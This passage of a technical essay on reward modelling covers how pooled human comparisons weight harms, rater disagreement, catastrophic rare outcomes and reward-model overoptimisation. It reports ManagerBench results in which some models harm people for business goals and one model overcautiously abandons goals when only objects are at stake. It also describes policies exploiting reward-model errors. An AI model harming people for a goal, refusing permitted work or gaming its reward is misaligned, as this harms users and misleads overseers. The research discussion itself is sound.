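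The usual reply is that anyone who acts under risk commits to an exchange rate between harms anyway. If the assistant reveals a patient's medication whenever this lowers the risk of a bleed by at least 1 in 1,000, and keeps quiet otherwise, it acts as if one bleed were as bad as 1,000 disclosures. An assistant that refuses every disclosure accepts any number of bleeds, and one that gives injury strict priority has to reveal anything that lowers the risk by even 1 in a billion. Nearly any medical fact could do that for someone, so in practice privacy would never count.

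There is also an argument for trading privacy against bleeds at a consistent rate. Suppose two clinics have 100,000 patients each. The assistant reveals each patient's medication in the first, where this lowers the risk of a bleed by 1 in 1,000, but refuses in the second, where it would lower the risk by 1 in 100. If the assistant did the reverse, the first clinic would have 100 more bleeds and the second 1,000 fewer. That would prevent 900 bleeds overall with the same number of disclosures.

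The argument is strong, but it assumes the disclosures are equally bad. If patients in the first clinic have agreed to share their records and those in the second have not, the disclosures are different harms, and we can't conclude anything from swapping them. The argument also concerns the policy rather than the rater, since a system's behaviour may imply that a bleed is as bad as 1,000 disclosures even though nobody involved believes this or has thought about it.

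*MANAGERBENCH* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) shows what implied rates can look like. In its tests, language models play a manager who can reach a business goal by harming people or, in a control set, by damaging cheap, replaceable objects such as furniture. Claude Sonnet 4 avoided harming people in 96% of cases but damaged objects to reach the goal in only 13% of control cases. GPT-4o avoided harming people in 44% of cases and damaged objects in 97% of control cases. Newer models have since replaced both. Every model tested avoided harm more often when it would affect more people, but the size of the benefit made little difference to the most cautious ones. Sonnet 4 behaved much as if avoiding harm had strict priority, but its caution extended to objects, so it usually gave up the goal even when no people would be harmed.

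A developer can test whether raters treat two harms as incommensurable. A rater who has an exchange rate between the harms should change her choices as the odds change, while one who finds them incommensurable may stay near 50% over a wide range of odds, because a small improvement to one option doesn't make it better than the other. The even split would then correspond to a range of exchange rates, and reporting a single number from the middle would be falsely precise. Offering an answer such as "neither is better", as Bigman and Gray did with equal treatment, would help the developer tell the two kinds of rater apart.

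Strict rules are also more practical for some harms than for others. An assistant cannot promise never to contribute to an injury, since almost any medical answer carries some risk. It can follow a rule against deliberate lying, because it can always decline to answer. A rater who always rejects the lie about the recalled painkiller may be following such a rule or giving lies a very large weight. Both would produce the same choices until she saw a case where the alternative to lying was bad enough.

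## When people disagree about which harms matter most

Even if every rater knew exactly how much of one harm they would accept to avoid another, raters would differ on the amount. A reward model combines all their choices into one score per answer, so fitting the scores also determines how much each rater's view counts. Developers rarely choose this weighting deliberately.

### How much people disagree

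In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people in the United States to rate how harmful 150 requests to an AI system were, from 0 (for example, a question about the weather) to 100 (for example, a question about trafficking children). A language model had written versions of many requests at 11 levels of harm. The researchers drew 84% of their selection from the middle five levels, where they expected more disagreement.

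People gave higher ratings to requests that involved direct danger, such as harm to children, self-harm or crime. When the analysis controlled for a request's other features, psychological and social harm were associated with lower ratings. Request features explained 27% of the variation in ratings. The raters' traits explained only 2.3%, or 6.9% when the analysis included interactions between traits, such as political views and experience of online abuse. People who had encountered more abuse online tended to give higher ratings, while men, liberals and people with more education tended to give lower ones. Some traits also changed how much a particular harm affected ratings, but these effects were small.

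A rater's background is therefore a weak predictor of her ratings, and her earlier ratings are a better one. Li and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 one person's ratings of 100 requests and had it predict her ratings of the other 50. Its average error was 19.6 points, compared with 25.4 when it saw the group's average ratings instead. Part of this gain may come from learning how a person uses the scale. For example, she may rank the requests exactly as other people do but rate them all 20 points higher, and 100 examples would be enough to show this.

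*DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026), from Microsoft, reports how four raters with experience of disability scored 175 prompts from 1 to 5. The prompts covered 12 kinds of harm to disabled people. The raters ranked the kinds of harm almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.99, but their median ratings ranged from 2 to 4. Comparing the kinds of harm only in pairs would have hidden this difference. Even with the ratings, a developer can't tell whether the strictest rater considers these harms more serious or just uses higher numbers.

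They agreed less about the AI models' responses. Two raters labeled each of 525 responses as harmful or safe and disagreed on 143 of them (27%). Raters agreed most about physical harm and stereotyping and least about pity. A fifth rater settled the disputes and judged 57 of the disputed responses harmful, which raised the overall share of harmful responses from 17.5% to 23.6%. A different fifth rater could have produced a noticeably different figure.

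Erasure, which means ignoring a disability where it matters, was among the harms these four rated highest. In the general sample, social harms were associated with lower ratings and physical dangers with higher ones, and erasure is closer to the social harms. The two studies used different prompts, so the comparison is only suggestive. But if the people affected by a harm recognise it more readily than others and make up a small share of the raters, pooled scores will mostly reflect the views of people it doesn't affect.

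### A small gain for many and a large loss for a few

Suppose a user asks an assistant how to prepare for a trip. It can give short advice, which is worth 0 to everyone, or list everything that might go wrong. The list is worth 1 to 90% of people. The other 10% have severe anxiety, and for them it is worth −50. Its average value is

$$0.9\times1-0.1\times50=-4.1.$$

If every rater always picks the answer that is better for her, the list wins 90% of comparisons, and its fitted score is $\ln 9\approx2.2$ higher than that of the short advice. The gap would be the same whether the anxious people lost 5, making the list worth 0.4 on average, or 5,000, making it worth −499.1.

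Noisy choices add little information about how much the anxious people lose. With a noise scale of 1, the 90% pick the list 73% of the time and the anxious people almost never do, so the list still wins 66% of comparisons and its score is 0.65 higher. Reducing the loss from 50 to 5 raises the list's win rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

### Pooled comparisons and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not given to the reward model. The rater's anxiety is one example, as are the criterion she was told to apply and her momentary mistakes. In the paper's illustration, an assistant helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an aid programme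 for low-income students. Training on their comparisons makes the assistant mention the grant less, so most users have a little less to read, but low-income students may miss out on money they need for college.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks options by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons that an option wins against the others. The theorem assumes unlimited data, raters who compare every pair equally often, and a model that can give each option any score. It holds because fitting makes each option's predicted wins equal its actual wins, so an option that wins more often must get a higher score.

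Ranking by Borda count differs from following the majority. Suppose people rank three answers in two ways.

| Share of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | A | B | C |
| 40% | B | C | A |

A beats each of B and C in 60% of comparisons, so its Borda count is 60%. B beats A in 40% and C in 100%, so its Borda count is 70%. The fitted scores are 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C, and a policy trained on them would favour B, although most people prefer A to either alternative. A may also have the highest average value. If the larger group values A at 10, B at 1 and C at 0, and the smaller group values B at 2, C at 1 and A at 0, the averages are 6 for A, 1.4 for B and 0.4 for C.

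If raters had never seen C, A would have scored higher than B, so including C changes the result even though nobody ranks it first. The outcome can therefore depend on which inferior answers a developer happens to show raters.

The Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If the larger group claims to prefer C to B, B's Borda count falls to 40% and C's rises to 50%. A stays at 60% and now comes first, so the group gets its favourite by lying about the other two. Paid contractors have little to gain from this, so it is a more realistic concern when a product learns from its own users, who will be affected by the result.

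### When the scores match average value

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooled scores do rank options by average value when each option's value varies from person to person in the same way, for example when the values follow independent normal distributions with the same spread. The trip example breaks this assumption, because the short advice is worth the same to everyone while the list ranges from −50 to 1. An answer that badly hurts a few people will usually have a similarly uneven spread, so the result is least likely to apply to the harms that matter most.

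They also prove that no method can always recover the order of average values from comparisons alone. In the trip example, perfectly consistent raters produce the same data whether the loss is 5 or 50, but the list is better on average if the loss is 5 and worse if it is 50.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the scores reflect an option's Borda count, which is the average of its percentile positions in people's own rankings, instead of its value. If an answer would seriously injure one person and another merely finds it the dullest of ten, both rank it last, and both count equally against it. This works against the students who need the grant. But Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous too, and percentile positions limit those people's influence.

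### Giving each answer a range of scores

One proposed method, distributional preference learning, trains a reward model to output a range of possible scores for each answer. One version gives each answer a normal distribution with its own mean and variance, as in the model that *Utility Engineering* fitted to the choices of language models. The other divides the probability among a fixed set of evenly spaced scores. A wide range suggests that hidden context affects how people judge the answer, although scores can also spread out for other reasons.

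In a small simulation, options were numbered from 0 to 1, and each option's average value equaled its number. Everyone agreed on the value of options below 0.8, but above that, half of people valued an option at twice its number and the rest valued it at 0. Option 0.9 was worth 0.9 on average but won only half its comparisons, the same share as option 0.4. Ordinary training followed the share of comparisons won (the Borda count), so it undervalued the disputed options. Distributional training gave those options wide ranges, correctly reflecting the disagreement.

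The main experiment used a public dataset from Anthropic. Raters had chosen the more helpful and honest answer in half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. The team trained reward models on the mixture without indicating which criterion applied to each comparison. It then collected prompts designed to draw harmful answers from a chatbot, paired a safe answer with a harmful one for each prompt, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer higher.

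| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal range, mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal range, 1st percentile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Evenly spaced scores, mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
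| Evenly spaced scores, 1st percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

When answers were ranked by mean score, both distributional models preferred harmful answers more often than the ordinary model did. The improvement came from ranking answers by the 1st percentile of their score range instead, which penalises an answer that does well on one criterion and badly on the other. The ranges also showed that the data mixed the two criteria. In the normal-distribution version, the answers themselves accounted for 53% of the variation in scores when the data covered both helpfulness and harmlessness, compared with 89% for helpfulness alone and 77% for harmlessness alone.

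The experiment compared existing answers and did not train a policy on the new scores. Training tends to push a policy toward answers that the reward model misjudges, so the benefit in practice could be smaller.

Ranking by the 1st percentile is also strict, because it accepts an answer over a fixed alternative only if the answer wins more than 99% of comparisons. In the trip example, suppose the short advice has a fixed score of 0. To match a 90% win rate, the normal distribution of the list's scores must have a mean 1.28 standard deviations above zero, which puts its 1st percentile 1.04 standard deviations below zero. The assistant then gives the short advice, which is right if the anxious people lose 50 but wrong on average if they lose 5. The rule makes the same choice in both cases because it depends on how often people disagree and doesn't measure how much anyone would lose.

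### How much average value can be lost

The trip example shows that pooled scores can favour the wrong answer. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how bad the result can be in general. They assume that people value each option between 0 and 1 and choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, with the same noise scale $k$. A training method's distortion is the best achievable average value divided by the average value the method delivers, for the population where this ratio is largest, given unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2.5 means the method may deliver only 40% of the best achievable value.

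If each person makes one comparison and there are many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}}.$$

The distortion of ordinary RLHF is at most the square of this figure if there is no penalty for moving away from the original model.

| Noise scale | Best guarantee of any method | Upper limit for RLHF without a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
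| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The guarantees get worse as people choose more consistently. Win rates reflect the average strength of people's preferences only until the rates start to level off, which happens sooner when choices are more consistent.

The lower limit comes from populations whose choices are uninformative. Suppose the noise scale is 5, and 20% of people value option X at 1 and every other option at 0, while the other 80% value X at 0 and every other option at 0.1. The smaller group nearly always picks X, and the larger group picks the other option 62% of the time. X then wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, and the other options also split evenly with each other. X is worth 0.20 on average and the others 0.08 each, but a developer who sees only even splits can't tell that X is the best option.

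One method, Nash learning from human feedback, does achieve the best possible guarantee. It searches for a policy that no permitted alternative would beat in more than half of comparisons, rather than fitting scores. That policy often mixes several answers. Gölz and colleagues prove that the guarantee holds whichever pairs raters compare and however closely the policy has to stay to the original model.

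Ordinary RLHF has no such protection. Suppose the noise scale is 10, and 2 people in 10,000 value answer B at 1 and answers A and C at 0. Everyone else values C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0. B beats C in about 2.5 comparisons in 10,000, mostly because of its few supporters, while A beats C in about 2.2. If nearly all comparisons involve C, the fitted scores put B above A. This is harmless if the policy can give C, but if the policy has to stay close to an original model that almost never gives C, it can only choose between A and B. It will then favour B, although A's average value is 500 times B's. In the worst case, the distortion grows exponentially with the noise scale.

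That example depends on a mismatch between the answers raters compare and the answers the original model gives. Developers often collect comparisons of answers from the model they are about to train, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the distortion can be when the two match. Their results also cover only worst cases, so they don't predict the loss for an ordinary group of raters.

A bad choice can also have a low distortion, because the ratio depends on where zero lies. Adding 50 to every value in the trip example and dividing by 51 fits the values onto a scale from 0 to 1. The list is then worth 0.90 on average and the short advice 0.98. Choosing the list gives a distortion of only 1.09, although it still leaves people 4.1 units worse off on average on the original scale.

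### Counting only who wins each comparison

Since no method works for every population, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, look for an assumption under which average value can be recovered. They show that, for normally distributed data, ordinary training misses this average because it weights each person by the average variance of her choices. People with firm preferences therefore get less weight. Someone who picks option A 99% of the time has a variance of about 0.01, compared with 0.25 for someone who picks it half the time.

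Aouad and colleagues conclude that training ignores the people who care most. That seems too strong, because their formula multiplies each person's weight by the strength of that person's preferences. As those preferences grow stronger, the weight falls in proportion, so the person's influence levels off instead of disappearing. But someone who cares a hundred times as much as an already decided person has hardly any more influence.

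Their sign estimator changes only the loss function. It penalises a model for putting the wrong option first, whereas ordinary training penalises it for mispredicting how often people prefer one option to another. In the example with two groups, the order A, B, C agrees with 220 of every 300 comparisons, and the order B, A, C with 200. The sign estimator therefore puts A first, while ordinary training put B first.

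The method recovers the order of average values if people's values are spread symmetrically around the average. Differences above and below the average then cancel out, so the option with the higher average also wins more than half of its comparisons. The trip example is far from symmetrical, because a few people suffer a severe loss and no one's value is as far above the average. The sign estimator would choose the list there as well.

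The sign estimator did better than ordinary training in a simulation. The team took 200 personas from a larger set that other researchers had based on long interviews with real people. GPT-4o-mini then estimated how likely each persona was to prefer one answer to another, for 43,834 pairs. Each persona's values were a weighted sum of features of the answers, so the team could calculate the true average weights. With 200,000 comparisons, the weights from ordinary training pointed 63 degrees away from the true ones, compared with 41 degrees for the sign estimator. The share of pairs on which the learned scores disagreed with the true average fell from about 12% or 13% to 8%. The sign estimator also did better than a method that sorts people into two, three or five groups, even though that method used information about which comparisons came from the same person.

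The symmetry assumption did not hold exactly in this test, which suggests that the method tolerates some departure from it. But the pairs came from a dataset about helpfulness, and two personas' chances of preferring an answer differed by only 10 percentage points on average. The test contained no large minority losses. In general, the estimator recovers only the order of the options, but valuing a gamble also requires the relative sizes of their values. The estimator recovers these if values are a weighted sum of features, as in the simulation.

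### Giving each group its share

When 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% another, both RLHF and Nash learning will always give the first answer unless a penalty prevents it. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving each answer about as often as people rank it first.

Pairwise comparisons don't reveal exactly how many people rank an answer first, but they do set a limit. Everyone whose favourite is A prefers A in every comparison, so A's supporters can't be a larger share than A's lowest win rate. The method takes this lowest win rate $u_i$ for each answer and gives the answer with probability

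$$\pi(y_i)=\frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}.$$

In the example with two groups, the lowest win rates are 60% for A, 40% for B and 0% for C. The policy gives A 60% of the time and B 40%, which exactly matches the sizes of the two groups. The match is usually less exact when there are more answers and the rankings vary more.

The rule also prevents a group with share $w$ from raising its favourite's probability above $(1+w)/2$ by misreporting. This limit is weak for a small group, since it allows 10% of people to reach 55%, but actual gains can be much smaller. In the team's test on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, misreporting raised the probability of a group's favourite by an average of 6.1 percentage points under RLHF, 1.2 points under Nash learning and less than 0.1 points under one version of the proportional method.

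Making a policy proportional makes its choices somewhat less popular. RLHF's choice of film won 78% of comparisons against a film picked at random, while the fully proportional policy's choice won 60%. But the proportional policy recommended every film at least 49% as often as its share of supporters would justify, whereas RLHF never recommended some people's favourites. A developer can adjust the method to favour the majority more, but Kim, Zhang and colleagues prove that no method can both guarantee each group a share and always give an answer that beats every other by majority vote.

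The results for language models are less clear. The team trained a 3-billion-parameter model with the proportional method and compared it with one trained by direct preference optimisation. For each kind of answer, they divided how often the model gave it by the share of people who prefer it. On prompts where people want different styles, the proportional method raised the lowest of these ratios from 0.38 to 0.50, with hardly any loss in win rate. On prompts where people want different levels of expertise, the lowest ratio rose only from 0.13 to 0.14. GPT-4.1 both made the comparisons and sorted the answers into groups, so errors in its judgments affect both the training and the test.

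The policy's main safety weakness is that it chooses at random who gets which answer. In the trip example, it gives the list to 90% of people, including 90% of those with severe anxiety. The average value rises only from −4.1 to −3.7.

### What a pooled score should represent

These methods differ partly because they pursue different goals. Four common ones lead to different advice in the trip example.

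| Goal | If anxious people lose 50 | If anxious people lose 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average welfare | Short advice | List |
| Majority choice | List | List |
| Proportional influence | List for 90% of requests | List for 90% of requests |
| Protecting the worst off | Short advice | Short advice |

Average welfare is the only goal of the four that responds to the change in the size of the loss. Aouad and colleagues support it with a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. If each person's preferences and society's preferences all satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and society is indifferent between two options whenever everyone is, then society must rank options by a weighted sum of people's utilities. Harsanyi also argued that someone who had an equal chance of being anyone would choose the option with the highest average welfare. The usual objection is that enough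 small gains can outweigh a terrible loss. If the list were worth 1 to 99.9% of people and −900 to the rest, its average would still be slightly positive.

Majority choice doesn't require measuring how much anyone cares. Each person counts once, and exaggerating achieves nothing when there are only two options. This makes it a good method when people's stakes are similar, but when stakes differ, the same minority can lose badly every time. With three or more options there may be no majority winner, because majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Ordinary reward modelling is not a reliable way to get majority rule, because it follows the Borda count, which can pass over an option that beats each of the others by majority vote.

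Proportional influence makes most sense for questions of taste or legitimate controversy, where an assistant that always gave the majority's favourite answer would be monotonous or one-sided. It is a poor rule for serious harms. If 5% of people prefer an answer that includes a dangerous dose, their preference doesn't justify giving it 5% of the time.

The philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known argument for protecting the worst off. He held that people who didn't know their own place in society would choose principles that make the worst position as good as possible. Harsanyi replied that only extremely cautious people would reason this way, so their dispute is partly about risk attitude. Rawls meant his rule for the basic institutions of a society, and it is harder to apply to single answers. Almost any answer leaves someone slightly worse off, and if the anxious people lost only 0.01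 from the list, a developer following the rule would still have to withhold the list from everyone else. The developer also has to know who the worst off are. According to Kim, Zhang and colleagues, methods that maximise the satisfaction of the least satisfied group generally need labels showing which group each rater belongs to.

Majority choice and proportional influence ignore the size of each person's loss, which is hard to defend when an assistant's mistakes can injure people. Maximizing average welfare and protecting the worst off both account for severe losses, but they require a developer to compare one person's loss with another's.

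### Comparing how much different people care

The economist Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that comparisons of satisfaction between people have no scientific basis, since nobody can observe another person's satisfaction. Choices between gambles don't solve this problem, because they only measure how bad one person considers each harm relative to the others. Each person's scale still has its own zero and unit.

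Suppose choices between gambles show that one rater considers an injury 500 times as bad as a lost day, and another considers it 5,000 times as bad. If a developer assumes that a lost day is equally bad for both raters, the injury is on average 2,750 times as bad. If she assumes instead that the injury is equally bad for both, a lost day is 1/500 as bad as the injury for one rater and 1/5,000 as bad for the other. The average is 0.0011, which makes the injury about 909 times as bad as a lost day. The two figures differ by a factor of about three, even though the developer measured each rater's preferences perfectly.

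Any solution involves a moral judgment about what to hold equal. Giving everyone the same range, from 0 for their worst outcome to 1 for their best, prevents anyone from gaining influence by claiming enormous stakes. But it also treats a person who risks losing her life as if she had no more at stake than a person who risks losing an afternoon. Using a common reference point such as death preserves these differences, but assumes that death is equally bad for everyone. A developer could also compare outcomes by public standards, such as days in hospital or years of life lost, instead of by satisfaction. This is easier to check and to defend to the people affected, but it can miss harms, such as erasure, that are recognised mainly by the people who experience them.

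The strength of a preference also means different things in different cases. The anxious people in the trip example would suffer the loss themselves, so a larger loss is a good reason to give them more weight. The people who rated requests in *PLURIHARMS* were mostly judging what might happen to others. If one of them is more outraged than the rest by a request about a political topic, it is much less clear that her view should count for more.

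Sometimes a developer can avoid pooling preferences. If the assistant asks users whether long lists of dangers upset them, it can give the list to the 90% who say no and the short advice to everyone else. The average value is then 0.9, and nobody is worse off than with the short advice. This works because each user bears the consequences of the answer she gets. It doesn't help when an answer could injure someone outside the conversation, who can't tell the assistant what she would lose.

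## Rare and catastrophic outcomes

A developer who can't ask people what they would lose has to learn it from comparisons, and the worst harms may be too rare to appear in any. Suppose a health assistant's answers lead to a disaster, such as a fatal overdose, in 1 of 100,000 cases. If raters make 25,000 comparisons and each one covers a single case, the chance that the disaster appears even once is

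$$1-(1-0.00001)^{25{,}000}\approx 22\%.$$

If a disaster has a 1 in 100,000 chance of appearing in any given comparison, a 95% chance of seeing it at least once would take about 300,000 comparisons. At the same rate per conversation, an assistant that handles 10 million conversations a day would cause about 100 of these disasters daily.

A disaster that appears in only one of 25,000 comparisons also has little effect on the reward model. If the model scores the disaster 4.6 above the better answer, instead of far below it, the mistake adds less than 0.0002 to the average loss. And if raters click the wrong button 1% of the time, the data contain about 250 wrong labels, which look just like the label on the disaster.

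More data would not solve the whole problem, because scores saturate once nearly everyone agrees. If 99% of raters reject the disaster, it scores only 4.6 below a good outcome. Now let a policy choose between that good outcome and a risky option, which improves on it by $g$ with a probability of 99% and ends in the disaster otherwise. A policy that maximises expected score takes the risk if

$$0.99\,g-0.01\times4.6>0,$$

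so any gain above about 0.05 is enough. A score gap of that size corresponds to a 51% win rate. The policy would therefore accept a 1 in 100 chance of killing someone for an improvement that raters barely notice. If the disaster scored 10,000 below the good outcome, the gain would have to exceed 101.

### Chance, uncertainty and disagreement

Making the system cautious, so that it considers bad possibilities as well as the average, may address only some of the risk. An answer's value can vary for several reasons, and a method may account for one of them and leave out the rest.

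Chance in the world means the same answer leads to different outcomes for different users. Uncertainty about the score means the developer does not know what the answer is worth, perhaps because raters saw few answers like it. Disagreement among raters means they value the same outcome differently.

Suppose three answers each have a value of 2 with a weight of 90% and −8 with a weight of 10%, so each averages 1. For the first answer, the weights are the chances of a good or bad outcome. For the second, they are the developer's degrees of belief about what the answer is worth to everyone. For the third, they are shares of the population. The alternative is a safe answer worth 0.5. The table shows how each answer does if the developer looks at the worst tenth of one kind of spread and averages over the other two.

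| Developer is cautious about | Outcome varies by chance | Score is uncertain | People disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | −8 | 1 | 1 |
| Uncertainty | 1 | −8 | 1 |
| Disagreement | 1 | 1 | −8 |

Each kind of caution rejects one answer and prefers the other two to the safe answer. This follows from the definitions, but it is easy to forget when someone calls a method "robust" without saying what it is robust to.

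The kinds of spread also have different consequences for a system with a million users. If outcomes vary by chance, about 100,000 users lose 8. If people disagree, about 100,000 users also lose 8, but they are the same people every time. If the score is uncertain, there is a 90% chance that nobody loses anything and a 10% chance that all million users lose 8. Errors in the score are therefore the most likely source of a disaster that affects every user at once. Uncertainty about the score is also the only kind of spread that more data can reduce.

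Real data mix rater disagreement, model uncertainty, and chance in outcomes. In distributional preference learning, for example, an answer can get a wide range of scores because raters disagree or because the model has seen too few similar answers. The range reflects almost none of the chance in outcomes, since raters don't see what happens after the answer.

### How training finds the errors in a score

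Training a policy on a reward model favors answers that the model overrates, even if the model's errors average out to zero. Suppose a developer generates 64 equally good answers, and the errors in their scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The answer with the highest score will on average be overrated by about 2.3. If the answers also differ in true value, with the same standard deviation, the highest-scoring answer will on average score about 3.3 above the mean but be only about 1.7 better, because half of its lead is error.

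Training a policy can magnify errors much more than picking the best of 64 answers. In the earlier formula for the ideal policy, an answer's probability grows exponentially with its score. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on training image generators, uses this relation to explain why a policy comes to favour overrated outputs.

A harm that is rare in the training data can therefore become common after training. Suppose the original model gives a disastrous answer 1 time in 100,000, and the reward model, which was trained on no comparisons involving that answer, scores it 1 point above all the others. With $\beta=0.1$, the ideal policy multiplies the answer's odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and gives it 18% of the time.

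### When errors have heavy tails

Developers rely on the penalty for moving away from the original model to limit such errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that the penalty's ability to do this depends on how common extreme errors are. The paper writes the learned score as $U=V+X$, where $V$ is the true value and $X$ is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ eventually falls more slowly than $e^{-tx}$ for every positive $t$, and light-tailed otherwise.

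The argument rests on a trade-off between the size of an error and how often the policy exploits it. A policy can raise its average score by 10 if, in 1% of cases, it gives an answer that the reward model overrates by 1,000, or if, in 0.001% of cases, it gives one overrated by a million. The table shows the resulting Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model. The original model's probability of giving an answer with error $t$ is $e^{-t}$ in the light-tailed case and $e^{-\sqrt t}$ in the heavy-tailed case.

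| Error exploited | Share of answers | Divergence, light tail | Divergence, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 9.9 | 0.26 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 10 | 0.010 |

With a heavy tail, the policy's penalty shrinks as it exploits rarer and larger errors, whereas with a light tail the penalty stays about the same. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed score, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average score with arbitrarily small divergence from the original model. If the true value has a light tail, that policy is no better than the original model. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty makes the true value grow without limit too.

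The word "catastrophic" in the title describes the failure of training, not harm to people, because a policy that is no better than the original model may be harmless. But the penalty is also worrying for disasters, because it depends on how far the probabilities move and not on how much harm the move causes. Raising an answer's probability from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 gives a divergence of only about 0.08, however harmful the answer is.

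Kwa and colleagues also checked whether real reward models have heavy tails. They scored 30,000 sequences of random text with two open reward models, and 16,000 sequences written by a language model with the larger of the two. The scores looked roughly normal in most cases, and one case was ambiguous. They then searched for text that the larger reward model overrated. The best example scored about 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3. The language model was so unlikely to write this text that producing it 1% of the time would require a divergence of 13, and would raise the average score by only about 0.02.

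This is reassuring about those two models, but a light-tailed score only suggests that the errors are light-tailed and does not prove it. Kwa and colleagues also accept that real errors are probably not independent of true value. They say that the exploitative policies are only one family of high-scoring policies, so the theorem does not imply that training will find them.

They point out that a bounded score would prevent the problem. When disasters are possible, a developer should be careful about which end she bounds. An upper limit stops the policy from getting extreme scores for overrated answers, but a lower limit restricts the penalty for the worst harms, so a fatal dose might score no worse than a rude reply.

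Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, change the penalty instead. They use Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to answers whose probability has risen by a large factor. At order 2 it is

$$D_2=\ln\sum_y\frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}.$$

In the heavy-tailed example, this penalty is 22 for the error of 1,000 and 977 for the error of a million, so it is now larger for rarer errors. Raising an answer's probability from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 carries a penalty of 4.6 instead of 0.08. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of heavy tails, a fixed limit on this kind of divergence also limits how far the score can rise. In their experiments, which include rewards with artificially heavy tails and text designed to fool the reward model, higher-order penalties kept the learned score closer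 to the score used as a stand-in for true value.

Rényi divergence of order 2 is never smaller than Kullback–Leibler divergence, so under the stricter penalty the same numerical limit rules out more policies, including good ones that often give answers the original model rarely gave. The penalty is a precaution against errors in the score, and it does not discourage a dangerous answer that the original model already gives often.

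### Pessimistic reward models

Penalising distance treats every unfamiliar answer as suspect. A pessimistic reward model instead gives an answer a low score unless the comparisons support a high one. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, train one in two steps. They fit an ordinary reward model $r$, then adjust it to solve

$$\min_r\max_\pi\;\big[V_r(\pi)-V_r(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]+c\,\mathcal{L}(r).$$

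Here $V_r(\pi)$ is the average score of policy $\pi$, $\mathcal{L}(r)$ is the usual loss on the comparisons, and $c$ sets how much fitting those comparisons matters. In practice, a language model writes 64 answers to a prompt, and the answer that the current reward model scores highest is selected. Training then lowers this answer's score relative to that of an ordinary answer, unless doing so would make the reward model mispredict the raters' choices. This removes the advantage of overrated answers but preserves most of the advantage of answers that raters preferred.

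Xu and colleagues tested the method on summaries of online posts, using models with 1 billion parameters. The table shows how often an AI judge preferred the trained policy's summary to a human one.

| Reward model | With a Kullback–Leibler penalty | Without a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Without the penalty, training on the ordinary model gave very poor results, while training on the pessimistic model gave the best result of the four. Ordinary performance barely fell when pessimism replaced the penalty, and fell by about four percentage points when the developer used both. Pessimism also helped when the developer picked the best of 64 summaries, raising the win rate from 32.0% to 39.2%.

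The penalised policies in this experiment had divergences of 9.2 and 11.6. Both are more than 100 times the divergence needed to turn a one-in-a-million answer into a one-in-a-hundred answer, so an ordinary penalty can still allow rare answers to become common.

It is less clear how much pessimism helps with disasters. If the original model gives a disastrous answer 1 time in 100,000, a batch of 64 answers will contain one for about 1 prompt in 1,560, so the adjustment may rarely affect such answers. Xu and colleagues also prove that the resulting policy is nearly as good as any best-of-64 policy that the data cover well, but their bound contains the factor $(1+e^R)^2$, where the scores run from $-R$ to $R$. This factor is about 14 for $R=1$ and about 485 million for $R=10$, so the guarantee would be practically useless on a scale wide enough to include disasters.

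A pessimistic model lowers a score only to the extent that the score is uncertain. If thousands of raters prefer a direct answer because they overlook a 1 in 1,000 risk of injury, the data firmly support the answer's high score, and the model will not lower it.

### Looking at the worst outcomes

Chance in the world calls for a different objective. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average over the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes:

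$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\frac1\alpha\int_0^\alpha F^{-1}(\tau)\,d\tau,$$

where $F^{-1}(\tau)$ is the value that a fraction $\tau$ of outcomes fall below. At $\alpha=1$ it is the ordinary average.

In the first example, the direct answer is worth 3 but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an injury worth −500, while the cautious answer is always worth 1.

| Share of outcomes considered | Value of the direct answer | Better answer |
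|---|---|---|
| All | 2.5 | Direct |
| Worst 10% | −2.0 | Cautious |
| Worst 1% | −47 | Cautious |

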